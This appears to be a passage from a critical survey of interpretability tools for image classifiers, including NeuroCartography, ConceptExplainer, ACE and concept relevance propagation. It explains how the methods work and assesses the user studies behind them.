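In the automatic baseline, the program picked the patches with the least certain predictions. It picked 10 with the object and 10 without in the first round, then 4 of each in each of the next three rounds. Extractors trained on patches chosen by a user did better for both objects tested, even when the user supplied only 8 patches of each kind (two per round), compared with the baseline's 22. For "standard objects", an extractor trained on about 3% of the data was right for 80% of its 100 highest-ranked patches.

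This supports the idea that a person adds something, but Zhao and colleagues don't say how many people did the labelling. The user also chose the patches and cropped them to the relevant part, and the baseline did neither. The researchers said their most important open question was which parts of the interface help most.

Toy cars were harder to extract, and even with all the available labels, fewer than half of the extractor's patches were correct beyond the first 50. The researchers then replaced the road network's activations with those of VGG-16, an image classifier trained on many kinds of object. Among the top 50 patches, the share of correct ones rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 for toy cars and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for dogs. The road network had learned to put all cargo into one class, which would have done little to help it distinguish a toy car from a dog.

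An extractor can fail because the network barely represents the concept or because the user's labels are poor. The user can't tell which unless she tries the same labels on another network.

### NeuroCartography: grouping channels by shared responses

Summit draws every channel separately, although several channels in a layer often respond to the same thing. For example, channels 460 and 483 in GoogLeNet's mixed4c layer both respond to dog faces. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021), from the Georgia Tech group that had built Summit, finds groups of such channels automatically.

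The program begins with the 200 photographs that activate each channel most strongly. For two channels in the same layer with sets A and B, it estimates the overlap

s = (photographs in both A and B) ÷ (photographs in A or B)

If the channels share 36 photographs, s is 36 ÷ 364, or about 0.1. Comparing every pair of channels directly would be slow, so the program uses a shortcut called min-hashing. It gives every photograph a random number and notes the lowest number in each channel's set. The chance that two channels have the same lowest number is exactly s. The program does this 6,000 times, arranges the results in 2,000 sets of three, and groups two channels if all three numbers match in at least one set. The probability of that is

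1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰

The probability is about 86% with 36 shared photographs and about 3% with 10. This step is deliberately loose, and it may group channels for cars with channels for roads because the same photographs contain both.

The next step separates them by where in a photograph each channel is active. The program takes up to 100 photographs from the group's sets and, for each one, divides the number of positions where both channels are active by the number where at least one is. If one channel is active at 20 positions and the other at 18, with 16 in common, the overlap is 16 ÷ 22, or 0.73. The same kind of shortcut then keeps channels together if their active positions overlap strongly. With the settings Park and colleagues chose, a photograph with an overlap of 0.9 almost always leads to a match, and one with an overlap of 0.5 almost never does.

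This works for cars and roads, which occupy different parts of a picture. But a match on a single photograph is enough to join two channels, and the program counts any activation above zero as active. Two channels that respond weakly across most of one photograph could therefore be joined.

### Following a concept across layers

NeuroCartography's main view is a class graph like Summit's, but its nodes are groups of channels. The size of a link between two groups is the average of the influences between their members, calculated as in Summit. Pointing at a group shows example patches for the channels in it.

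A second view maps the channels from every layer. The program trains a vector V for each channel, raising σ(Vᵢ · Vⱼ) for pairs of channels that share a top photograph and lowering it for random pairs. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. UMAP then reduces the vectors to two dimensions. Channels for dog faces, furry bodies and furry heads end up near each other, although they come from different layers.

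To follow a concept through the network, the user selects a group and starts Park and colleagues' "concept cascade". Without an input photograph, the program sets every value in the group's activation maps to 1 and computes how the later layers respond. Starting from "dog face" in mixed4c, the cascade reached groups for "furry dog face" and for dogs with black or brown fur. Some of these groups belonged to the graph of the selected class, "Maltese dog", and others were relevant to breeds such as beagles.

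A photograph of a dog activates the dog-face channels only where the face is. It also activates many other channels, some of which suppress channels later in the cascade. The cascade therefore shows which responses the network's weights make possible, and these may differ from the responses to an actual dog. Park and colleagues don't report comparing a cascade with the activations from photographs of dogs.

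A cascade from one curve detector in an early layer led to curve detectors in later layers. Other researchers had already found such channels by hand, so this was a small check against a known answer. The grouping step did not treat all curve detectors as one concept, because detectors for different orientations are active at different positions.

The developers also noticed a few channels far from all the others on the map, which turned out to respond to watermarks. They explained that a watermark can appear on a photograph of anything, so these channels respond together but rarely alongside the same content. Several of them also belonged to one group in mixed5b, which Park and colleagues took as confirmation. However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the map and the first grouping step use the same lists of 200 photographs. The finding rests on observation alone,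 as the paper doesn't report adding watermarks to photographs and counting how often the network's answers changed, which would have shown whether these channels affect its answers.

### 244 people judge the groups

Park and colleagues tested their groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each question showed example patches for six channels. In most questions, five of the channels came from one group and the sixth was an intruder, chosen at random from the rest of the network. In the others, all six were random. The researchers told participants that a question might contain three to five related channels or none, and asked them to select any that belonged together and describe them in a few words.

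Of the 99 sets of channels, 43% came from the program, 43% were picked by hand, and 14% were random. The researchers collected 3,374 judgements from 244 people.

| Source of the sets | Unrelated channels wrongly selected | Score for telling members from intruders | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked groups | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
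| Random channels | 30.6% | – | – |

The middle column shows the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group was selected by more participants than a randomly chosen intruder. Guessing would give 0.5. The researchers compared descriptions using a program that rates how close two phrases are in meaning, so that "dots" and "circles" count as similar. Descriptions of unrelated sets had an average similarity of 0.30.

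The automatic groups were nearly as easy to recognize as those picked by hand, and much easier than random channels. But people still included almost a third of the patches from random channels, even though these sets had no common theme. Anyone who browses channels without such a control could also see patterns that aren't there.

Two details may have inflated the main scores. The intruder could come from any layer, so it might have been an edge detector among dog-face detectors, which would be easier to spot than an intruder from a neighbouring group in the same layer. The score for telling members from intruders also leaves out everyone who saw no group, and the paper doesn't report how often people missed a real one.

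The experiment tested the groups but not the interactive tool. Participants saw patches in a questionnaire and never used the map, the class graph or the cascade. In the paper, only its authors and an invented user called Sarah use these. The results are good evidence that a group's patches belong together, but they give little reason to expect that browsing the graph would help someone understand a network.

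Park and colleagues also noted that a channel that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs can't be split between groups, and that a person has to name every group by hand. Later work took up both problems. *NeurFlow* (2025) first sorts the images that each neuron responds to into sets with similar content, then groups neurons by comparing those sets, so a neuron's responses to cats and to cars can be grouped separately. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) groups neurons whose text descriptions are similar in meaning, but still puts each neuron in only one group. Huang and colleagues pointed out that NeuroCartography never groups channels from different layers, so its concepts depend on the layer.

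### Agreement, improvement and coherence

Each study answered a different question about human judgement.

| System | What the researchers measured | People involved | Did they use the interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Naming | Share of responses with a name, and agreement between people | Five annotators | Yes, but without an alternative for comparison |
| ConceptExtract | Precision of the extractors, and accuracy of the networks after a change | An unstated number of people labelling, and one expert | The expert only watched a demonstration |
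| NeuroCartography | Coherence of groups of channels | 244 paid participants | No |

A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Suppose eight channels all respond to dog faces. Annotators would probably agree on the name, and paid participants would easily spot an intruder. Yet the network might classify dogs just as well without them, because other channels provide the same information. Conversely, artificial shadows might improve a network trained on road scenes even if the "shadow" extractor had mostly learned to find dark asphalt.

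Researchers could have applied all three measures to a single concept with modest effort. In the road case, a second person could have trained her own "shadow" extractor, and the overlap between the two sets of retrieved patches would have measured agreement. Strangers could then have judged whether the patches belonged together, before the researchers spent time on retraining. Groups of channels still lacked a measure of their effect on the network. Park and colleagues proposed removing channels from a group and tracking how accuracy changes, but left that experiment for later.

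## 2022: ConceptExplainer and its study with ten newcomers

Huang and colleagues regarded ConceptExtract and NeuroCartography as tools for experts. They designed ConceptExplainer for people who use a network in their work and have some technical background but have never built one. Such a person might want to know why a classifier confuses two animals without having to learn what a channel is. ConceptExplainer therefore describes the network through concepts. Each concept is a set of similar image pieces with a score for how it influences a class.

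Collecting examples for TCAV by hand would take too long for a network with 1,000 classes, so Huang and colleagues got their concepts from ACE, the automatic method from 2019.

### How ACE finds concepts

TCAV users can only test concepts they have already thought of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) wanted a method that would also find concepts nobody had thought of. They required that people find a concept's examples meaningful, that the examples resemble each other more than they resemble those of other concepts, and that the concept be necessary for the network to recognize the class.

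ACE starts with 50 training photographs of one class, such as police vans. It cuts each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, because large pieces tend to capture whole objects and small ones tend to capture textures. This gives about 7,250 pieces. ACE resizes each piece to fill the network's input, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late layer. It then uses k-means to sort the pieces into 25 groups with similar activations and keeps the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each group.

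Next, the program discards groups that are too small or whose pieces come from only a few photographs. For police vans, it keeps the asphalt group because asphalt appears in nearly every photograph, but discards a patch of grass that appears in only one. Finally, it computes a TCAV score for each remaining group, using the pieces as the concept's examples.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, and tested the results on 30 people. In one test, participants saw six image pieces and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. In another, they chose between four pieces from one concept and four random pieces from the same class, and picked the concept 95.6% of the time. When asked to describe the concept in one word, an average of 56% used the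 most common word or a synonym.

They also tested whether the network needs these concepts, a test that Park and colleagues had left for later with their groups of channels. They removed concepts from 1,000 validation photographs in order of importance, and in random order for comparison. Once the five most important concepts were gone, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. They also pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network named the right class for more than 80% of these collages. Zebra skin was enough for the network to answer "zebra", even without the animal's shape.

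Some of the concepts were surprising. The most important one for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked for that class.

They also described two weaknesses. Some groups made little sense to people, although none of these was among the five most important concepts for any class. ACE could also split what looks like one concept into several, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea, which all had similarly high scores.

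### From 143 classes to one collection of concepts

ConceptExplainer runs ACE on GoogLeNet with the same number of photographs and pieces, but by default it records activations at mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, and sorts each class's pieces into 10 groups instead of 25. Both changes could make the concepts less clear. With fewer groups, each has to include more pieces that don't resemble each other. Kim and colleagues had also shown that earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures, while later ones are better at matching objects.

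The program then keeps only the groups that pass the t-test Kim and colleagues used, which compares TCAV scores with 0.5. The test uses 20 concept vectors for each group instead of the usual 500. Huang and colleagues give the threshold as p > 0.01, presumably meaning p < 0.01.

The test removes concepts whose influence is inconsistent, but it can keep very weak ones. Suppose a concept's 20 scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then

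t = (0.55 − 0.5) ÷ (0.05 ÷ √20) ≈ 4.5

which is well above the cutoff of about 2.9. The concept passes, although it raises the class score for barely more than half of the photographs. Concepts that reliably lower a class's score also pass, and the interface marks them in red.

With these settings, 143 randomly chosen classes produced 1,211 concepts, about 8.5 per class on average. That is too many to compare by eye, so the program clusters the concepts again across classes. The user can choose the clustering method and the number of clusters. By default, the program picks the number with the highest silhouette score, which is high when concepts are much closer to their own cluster than to any other.

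If the snow behind huskies and the snow behind wolves are in the same cluster, the interface draws a link between the two classes, which could help explain why the network confuses them. But the program treats concepts as similar only if they share a cluster, so two nearly identical concepts on either side of a cluster boundary get no link.

### Classes, concepts and single photographs

Huang and colleagues spent about six months on sketches and prototypes. In the final version, the left side of the screen is for classes, the right side is for concepts, and the middle combines the two.

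On the left, a histogram shows how accurate the network is on each class, and the user can select part of it to see, for example, only the classes with low accuracy. Below it, a t-SNE map groups neighbouring classes into circles. Larger circles contain more classes, and a circle's colour shows the average accuracy of its classes. When the user selects some classes, a table called a confusion matrix shows how often the network gave each answer for each true label. Clicking on a cell opens the photographs counted in it.

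On the right, each concept is a hexagonal tile in a grid, with dark borders around the clusters. An early version drew the concepts as dots, which overlapped and were hard to select. Clicking a cluster lists its concepts by TCAV score, and clicking a concept shows its image pieces. The user can attach a note such as "wheels" to a cluster and save it for later.

In the middle, each selected class has a card that shows its concepts as circles, and horizontal lines connect circles from the same cluster. Opening a card lists the class's concepts from most to least influential, with five example pieces each. A matrix beside the list has a column for each photograph, and the colour of each cell shows how a concept influences the network's answer for that photograph. Clicking a column opens the photograph, and the user can outline the pieces that belong to each concept.

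### Zebras, tiger cats and jeeps

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the tool with three scenarios about an invented user, Michael. In the first, he sees that the zebra and lionfish classes share concepts, mostly stripes. The three most influential concepts for "zebra" are all stripes, and grassland and desert rank lower. He then finds a photograph of zebras that the network labelled "llama". The zebras in it are very small, and the main concepts present are grass and sky.

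The second scenario begins on the map of classes, where the circle containing "tiger cat" and "tabby" is red for low accuracy. It is next to the circle containing "zebra" and "tiger". Michael selects "tiger cat", "tabby" and "tiger", and the confusion matrix shows that GoogLeNet classified 11 photographs labelled "tiger cat" as "tiger". When he opens them, all 11 appear to show tigers, so the labels were apparently wrong.

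Later work by other researchers, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), supports this and traces the problem to how ImageNet was built. ImageNet's creators took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words, which defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat. They gathered photographs from the web and paid workers to confirm that each one showed the named object, without offering other labels. The tiger cat class ended up with striped house cats, South American wild cats and tigers.

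Kisel and colleagues ran the training photographs through OpenCLIP, a network that matches images to text. It labelled 23.8% of the tiger cat photographs as tigers, 57.2% as tabbies and only 6.9% as tiger cats. They consider 23.8% a fair estimate of the share of tigers, and OpenCLIP recognized 99.2% of the photographs in the real tiger class. Michael's count of 11 gives a similar share, 22%, if his matrix covers the 50 validation photographs of the class.

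The finding therefore reaches the second of the four levels, although the people who confirmed it were not studying the tool. It also means GoogLeNet is better at this class than its measured accuracy suggests.

The concepts contributed little to this discovery, because Michael found the tigers by opening a cell of the confusion matrix. A plain list of misclassified photographs would have shown him the same thing. Label errors are also common enough that someone browsing animal classes has a good chance of finding one. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that 12.3% of ImageNet's wildlife photographs have the wrong label, and that only 2 of 50 photographs in the black-footed ferret class show a black-footed ferret.

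Michael then turns to the concepts and is puzzled that tiger stripes don't raise the score for "tiger cat". He concludes that the tigers in the mislabelled photographs are too small for the network to detect their stripes easily. It seems at least as likely that the stripe concept points toward tigers, and that making a photograph more tiger-like lowers its score for "tiger cat". ACE drew its pieces from 50 tiger cat photographs, and if about a quarter of the class are tigers, roughly 12 of those photographs showed one. Huang and colleagues could have tested this explanation by removing the tigers and running the pipeline again.

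In the third scenario, Michael compares seven kinds of vehicle. The concepts they share include car windows, the sides of cars, wheels and city streets, but streets have little influence on "jeep". He looks through the jeep photographs and finds that many show deserts or woods and none show a city, which is an informal explanation for the weak influence of streets. He is also surprised that windows and car sides rank above wheels and headlights. Nobody covered up the windows or the wheels and measured the effect, so it remains unclear whether GoogLeNet depends more on windows than on wheels.

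### The study

Huang and colleagues recruited ten people who knew nothing about concept-based explanations and had not used GoogLeNet or ImageNet. Nine were graduate students in computer science at Arizona State University, and one was an analyst with two years' experience at a data company. A couple of them knew a little about machine learning, but none had expertise in developing neural networks.

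Each participant used the tool on a large screen in a quiet office. A researcher first introduced TCAV and ACE, demonstrated the interface and gave a simple practice task. Participants could ask questions and try things out until they felt ready, and then completed three tasks while thinking aloud.

| Task | What participants did | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Said which concepts they could understand, which influences made sense, and which photographs were interesting and why | One class the network recognizes well (zebra, tench or lionfish) and one it recognizes poorly (tiger cat, Appenzeller or seashore) |
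| 2 | Found the concepts that two easily confused classes share and those that set them apart | Tiger cat and tiger, Eskimo dog and Siberian husky, or police van and ambulance |
| 3 | Described what the network has and hasn't learned about vehicles | Fire engine, police van, school bus, jeep, cab, ambulance and beach wagon |

After the tasks, participants explored the network freely for at least ten minutes. Huang and colleagues had prepared a suggestion for anyone who didn't know where to start, and only one person asked for it. Sessions lasted 86 minutes on average, including the training and a closing questionnaire with 7-point ratings.

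Participants mostly rated the tool highly. Nine of the ten gave one of the top two scores for how easy it was to understand, and nine did so for how easy it was to learn. Ratings for ease of use were lower, with six people giving one of the top two scores and one giving a score near the middle of the scale. Ratings for the individual views were generally positive.

### Who noticed the tigers

The participants' comments are better evidence of understanding, and those about tigers are the clearest example. One participant (p3) remarked that real tigers were labeled "tiger cat". Another (p8) wondered why a tiger cat concept consisted of tiger stripes, then worked out the reason by looking at the photographs. The concept display helped here because it gave p8 something odd to investigate.

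These two participants noticed the tigers without being told to look for labelling errors. But the researchers had chosen the class, and the first task asked participants to find interesting photographs. The researchers had also already found the tigers and built a scenario around them.

The share of people who notice the problem may also be higher than two in ten, because not every participant worked on the "tiger cat" class. Each had a one in three chance of getting it in the first task, and those who didn't had a one in three chance of getting it in the second. If the draws were even, five or six of the ten would have seen it during the tasks.

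Two others definitely did. One (p2) described the green areas that the tiger and tiger cat photographs share, and said nothing about tigers in the comments that Huang and colleagues quote. The other (p7) asked why some tiger cat photographs were strongly influenced by the right concepts but still misclassified. Some of those photographs may well have been the mislabelled tigers, in which case p7 saw the error without recognizing it. Huang and colleagues don't say how many people saw the class and missed the problem.

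### Where participants got stuck

Participants could make sense of most concepts, but some seemed incomprehensible or noisy, which could slow their analysis. Huang and colleagues attributed this partly to the automatic extraction. The interface may also make the problem more visible. Ghorbani and colleagues had found that incoherent groups were never among a class's five most important concepts, but ConceptExplainer lists every concept that passes the filter, including less important ones.

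Four people (p1, p5, p6 and p8) found it hard to match a concept to the relevant parts of a photograph. ACE cuts every photograph at three scales, so one patch of fur can lie inside several larger pieces that belong to different concepts. These overlapping outlines may have contributed to the difficulty.

Three people (p1, p3 and p7) found photographs that seemed to contradict the influences on the screen. Besides p7's question about the tiger cats, p1 asked why cabs were "all negatively influenced but correctly classified". The interface couldn't answer either question, but the way TCAV works suggests an explanation. A concept's influence measures how one class's score would change if the photograph became slightly more like the concept, while the network's answer depends on which of the 1,000 classes has the highest score.

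Suppose a photograph scores 14 for "cab" and 9 for the runner-up. Every concept on the list might lower the "cab" score a little, and "cab" would still win easily. Similarly, stripes could raise the "tiger cat" score from 8 to 8.5 in a photograph that scores 11 for "tiger", and "tiger cat" would still rank below "tiger".

Huang and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the interface. They say GoogLeNet mistook a police van for an ambulance because the ambulance concepts had slightly more influence. By that reasoning, p1's cabs should have been misclassified too.

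The third puzzle is harder to resolve. Participant p3 asked why the letters of the word "police" had a negative influence on "police van", when Ghorbani and colleagues had found the police logo among the most important concepts for the same class. They used a different network and layer, so GoogLeNet may use the letters differently. The letters may also have shared a group with other pieces that count against the class, or the score may be unstable with only 20 vectors. A user could test whether the network relies on the letters by painting over the word in a few dozen images of police vans and counting how many it still recognizes, but the tool doesn't support this.

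Participants often dealt with such doubts by going back to the photographs, a sensible habit that led p8 to the tigers. Several looked through a class's images to see what it contained, then used that impression to judge the concepts. Huang and colleagues had not designed the tool for this, and they were also surprised by how much people used the views of single photographs.

### What three experts asked for

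To find out whether the tool could also suit specialists, Huang and colleagues held joint analysis sessions and interviews with three doctoral students who had at least three years' experience in AI research. All three said the tool was easy to understand after an explanation of the method and a tour of the interface.

One suggestion from the experts was to show the concepts beside the network's architecture and inner workings, so that a developer could trace unexpected behaviour to its source. One expert also wanted the interface to show more directly which concepts the network uses to tell two classes apart. ConceptExplainer shows what influences each class separately, so the user has to work out the difference. Huang and colleagues planned to look into combining concepts with the network's inner structure, but thought such a display would probably not suit beginners.

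Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) make a similar criticism in *ChannelExplorer*, arguing that concept tools, including ConceptExplainer, lack displays of individual channels and input images. The point about channels is fair, but ConceptExplainer does show single photographs. ChannelExplorer draws the network as a diagram and lets users open each layer to compare how its channels respond to different classes. One of the paper's four scenarios is again about finding mislabelled images.

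These small, exploratory sessions produced ideas for another version of the tool but no findings about any network the three students were working on.

### Was the study rigorous?

Huang and colleagues call their user study "rigorous" in the abstract, and they ran it carefully. All the participants had the same training and did the tasks in the same order, and a researcher listened for misunderstandings throughout. The team then sorted the comments with an established method for analysing interviews and reported the complaints as well as the praise.

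But the study had no baseline, so it can't show how much participants would have learned from something simpler. An obvious baseline would have been the confusion matrix and the photographs without any concepts, since those were all Michael needed to find the tigers.

The researchers also didn't score the answers. Participants summarized their conclusions aloud, and the paper quotes some of them but doesn't report how many were correct. Many of the questions, such as which concepts are comprehensible, have no correct answer, but the researchers could have checked the answers to others. For example, if a participant said that GoogLeNet recognizes zebras by their stripes, the researchers could have asked them to predict how it would classify a photograph of a zebra with the stripes removed, and then checked the prediction.

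Another weakness is that the program picked each participant's classes at random only from short lists the researchers had written. Zebra, lionfish, tiger cat, tiger and several of the vehicles also appear in Michael's scenarios, so participants mostly worked on examples the researchers already knew to be interesting. The ratings may also have been more favorable because three of the four researchers worked at the university where nine of the participants studied.

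In a stronger test, the researchers would have drawn classes at random from the 143 that the program had already processed, and independent reviewers would have checked the labels beforehand. Half of the participants would have used ConceptExplainer and the other half only the matrix and the photographs. The researchers could then have counted the real labelling errors each group found, its false alarms, and its correct predictions about altered photographs. The study would also have needed many more than ten participants, because a comparison between two groups of five would probably reveal only a very large difference.

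## 2022–2025: concept atlases and concept graphs for newer vision models

The doctoral students who tried ConceptExplainer wanted to see its concepts beside the network's inner workings. Between 2022 and 2025, machine-learning groups published three methods that come closer to showing both. The groups worked mainly on what to compute rather than on interfaces, and only one method has an interface that anyone can open in a browser. Two of the papers also cover vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and can combine information from distant patches even in its early layers.

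### Passing relevance through one channel

Hohman and colleagues had suggested that future versions of Summit could start from relevance scores instead of activations. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, took this approach for single photographs. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. If unit i feeds into unit j, its portion of j's relevance is

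R(i ← j) = (z_ij ÷ z_j) × R_j

Here z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j's sum, z_j is the whole sum, and R_j is unit j's relevance. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 4, and its sum of 8 came from two units that contributed 10 and −2. They receive relevances of 10 ÷ 8 × 4 = 5 and −2 ÷ 8 × 4 = −1, which still add up to 4. The negative relevance means the second unit counted against the class.

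LRP's single heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what the network found there. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with a network that estimates people's ages. The heatmaps highlighted the eyes for three faces, each from a different age group, but the channels behind them differed. The researchers linked the channels for the youngest face to large irises and those for the oldest to wrinkles.

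CRP adds a step to separate the channels. When the relevance reaches a chosen layer, the program sets it to zero for every channel except one, then continues down to the pixels. This produces a heatmap for that channel alone, with values that add up to the channel's contribution to the class score. In a photograph of a dog, for example, a fur channel and an eye channel each get their own map, and comparing the totals shows that the fur contributed more.

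Unlike Summit's counts, these totals depend on the class score. But relevance only divides up that score and doesn't measure the effect of removing the channel.

### Examples chosen by relevance

You can't tell from a heatmap alone what a channel detects, so CRP shows the heatmap beside dataset examples. Most earlier tools pick the photographs with the highest activation. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick those where the channel's relevance, summed over all positions, is highest. They call this relevance maximization (RelMax). They then use CRP to mask the parts of each photograph that don't matter to the channel.

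They argue that a photograph can activate a channel strongly without the channel affecting the network's answer. Examples chosen by relevance show how the network uses the channel, and these examples can differ from class to class. In VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, several channels seemed to respond to white strokes, judging by the examples with the highest activation. The examples with the highest relevance showed that the network used them to detect white strokes in writing.

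The dog-fur channel that Olah and colleagues studied also responded strongly to a spoon. Examples chosen by relevance to a dog breed would probably leave out the spoon, so a user would miss a clue that the channel responds to a texture. A user who wants to know what could mislead the network needs to see both the examples chosen by relevance and those chosen by activation.

### An atlas of one photograph

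Despite its name, a concept atlas is quite different from the activation atlases of 2019, because it labels the regions of a single photograph.

The program divides the photograph into superpixels and computes a CRP heatmap for each channel in a layer. For each superpixel, it adds up each channel's relevance over the pixels and marks the channel with the highest total on a map. A second map shows the channel with the second-highest total. In a superpixel on a bird's head, a channel for red spots might total 0.9, one for black eyes 0.7 and one for dots 0.1, so the first map would show red spots there. The atlas takes a few seconds to compute.

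Achtibat and colleagues made an atlas for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. Channels for a red spot and black eyes mattered most on the head, and two channels for dots covered most of the upper body. The red-spot channel was the second most important in part of the tail, which has a red stripe. An ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head, so a viewer could easily have overlooked the dots, which contributed most to the model's answer.

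The researchers named these concepts themselves and describe their reading of the examples as subjective. In the Interactive Naming study, annotators often gave different names to the same group of responses, so other people might label this atlas differently. The atlas also doesn't distinguish a region where three channels have almost equal totals from one where a single channel dominates.

CRP can also trace a channel's relevance back to channels in earlier layers. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a bird, the researchers traced a channel they called "animal on branch" to channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown textures and colourful feathers. The resulting graph resembles Summit's, but it explains one photograph instead of a class, and its links show how much relevance flowed between the channels.

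### Watermarks and buttons

In a photograph of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band that contained a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant channels in that band to zero, one after another, and recorded how the network's confidence changed. They concluded that the watermark helped the network recognize the safe but wasn't necessary.

They then searched in the other direction, from one of the watermark channels to the classes that relied on it most. These included "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", all of which had training photographs with similar watermarks, some hard to see with the naked eye. The same channel helped the network recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so the researchers warned that deleting it could harm classes for which it detects relevant features.

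This finding reaches the second of the four levels. Switching off the channels showed their effect on the network's prediction of "safe", and anyone can check the photographs for watermarks. But the researchers tested the channels this way on only one photograph of a safe, and they did not repair the network and measure its performance afterwards.

Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all responded to buttons. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were almost the opposite. The fourth channel mattered little to either class but a great deal to "typewriter keyboard". NeuroCartography, which groups channels by their activations, could put all four in one group and hide the differences the network relies on. This finding is at the first level because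 the researchers compared relevance scores but didn't switch off the channels.

### A test with a known answer

The human study in this paper is one of the better ones in the field because the researchers knew the right answers to the questions they asked. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They then showed people explanations of both networks' predictions for images with the border and asked whether the border had affected the prediction.

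The researchers randomly assigned workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to five groups of 25, and each group saw one kind of explanation. One group saw explanations from CRP, and the others saw LRP, Grad-CAM, SHAP or integrated gradients, which all highlight important parts of an image. The table shows the results for CRP, the next best method and the worst.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
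|---|---|---|
| CRP with examples chosen by relevance | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so people who saw integrated gradients learned almost nothing. Yet they were the most confident, at about 77%, followed by the CRP group at 76%. CRP helped people most but got the lowest rating for clarity.

The participants knew which fault to look for, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. CRP gave them example images as well as heatmaps, so we can't tell from the study which of the two helped. Even with CRP, people wrongly blamed the border in about 27% of the cases where it had no effect. Achtibat and colleagues say they chose 25 people per group so that the differences would be statistically significant. That is sound if they fixed the number in advance, but it overstates the certainty of the results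 if they kept adding people until the differences became significant. The main text doesn't make clear which they did.

The researchers released CRP as a Python library, along with the study materials, but not a browsing interface. Later papers mostly use it as a component. *Explainable concept mappings of MRI* (2024) used it to rank the channels of a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applied the library to a network that reads DNA sequences. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) extracted concepts with CRP and trained a simpler model on the relations between them. *LLEXICORP* (2025) used the output of methods like CRP to produce explanations for end users. These papers show that the computation is useful to other projects, but they don't test whether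 people learn more by exploring a concept atlas.

### Finding concepts in every layer

CRP treats each channel as a concept, although a channel can respond to several unrelated things. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) instead look for concepts as directions in activation space and link them from layer to layer. In neuroscience, a connectome is a complete map of the connections in a brain. They also criticize methods like LRP for explaining only one image at a time and for producing heatmaps that change when the photograph is slightly altered but not when the model is changed.

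VCC starts with 50 photographs of one class and a choice of layers. In the highest chosen layer, it groups positions with similar activations, which divides each photograph into a few regions. It then divides each region again using the activations in the next layer down. A region containing a whole truck might split into the cab, the wheels and the road, and the wheels might later split into patches of black and grey.

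ACE, the method behind ConceptExplainer, cuts up the photographs before considering any layer, so its pieces are the same size for every layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, they covered about 2% of the photograph, while VCC's regions grew from 4% in the first of four layers to 48% in the last. This growth matches the way later layers take in more of the image.

Next, the program blanks out everything outside each region, runs the result through the network and averages each channel's activations over all positions. A clustering algorithm sorts each layer's regions into 25 groups, and the program discards groups whose regions come from too few photographs. The centre of each remaining group is a concept. The photographs have class labels, but nobody has to name or label the concepts.

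### Measuring the links

To measure how much an earlier concept A contributes to a later concept B, Kowal and colleagues adapted TCAV. The program trains a concept vector v for A, using A's regions and a set of random images. For each region x that belongs to B, it computes the distance between the region's later activations and B's centre q:

d(x) = ‖f(x) − q‖

It then checks whether a small step along v makes this distance shorter:

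S(x) = −∇d(x) · v

The strength of the link is the share of B's regions for which S(x) is positive. If B stands for "wheel on the road" and has 40 regions, and a step toward "wheel" moves 34 of them closer to B, the link's strength is 0.85. The program repeats this with 20 sets of random images and drops links that fail a t-test. For links to the class itself, it uses the ordinary TCAV score.

The paper's formula has no minus sign, so a positive value would mean that the region moves away from B. The explanation in words makes the intention clear, and the program probably computes the intended value, because stronger paths through the graph went with higher class scores in the researchers' tests. Like TCAV scores, the link strengths measure how often a concept helps, not how much.

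Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by weakening them. For 50 ImageNet classes, they chose one concept at random in each of four layers and subtracted it from the network's activations. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, so the concepts do affect the network's predictions. This tests the method but does not confirm what any particular graph shows.

### What the graphs showed

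In VGG-16's graph for "tow truck", a concept for wheels and another for asphalt feed into a "wheel on the road" concept. In GoogLeNet's graph for "jay", the last layer has separate concepts for blue jays and other jays, and two for the background. The background concepts come from concepts for branches and leaves in the previous layer, and they contribute strongly to the network's prediction.

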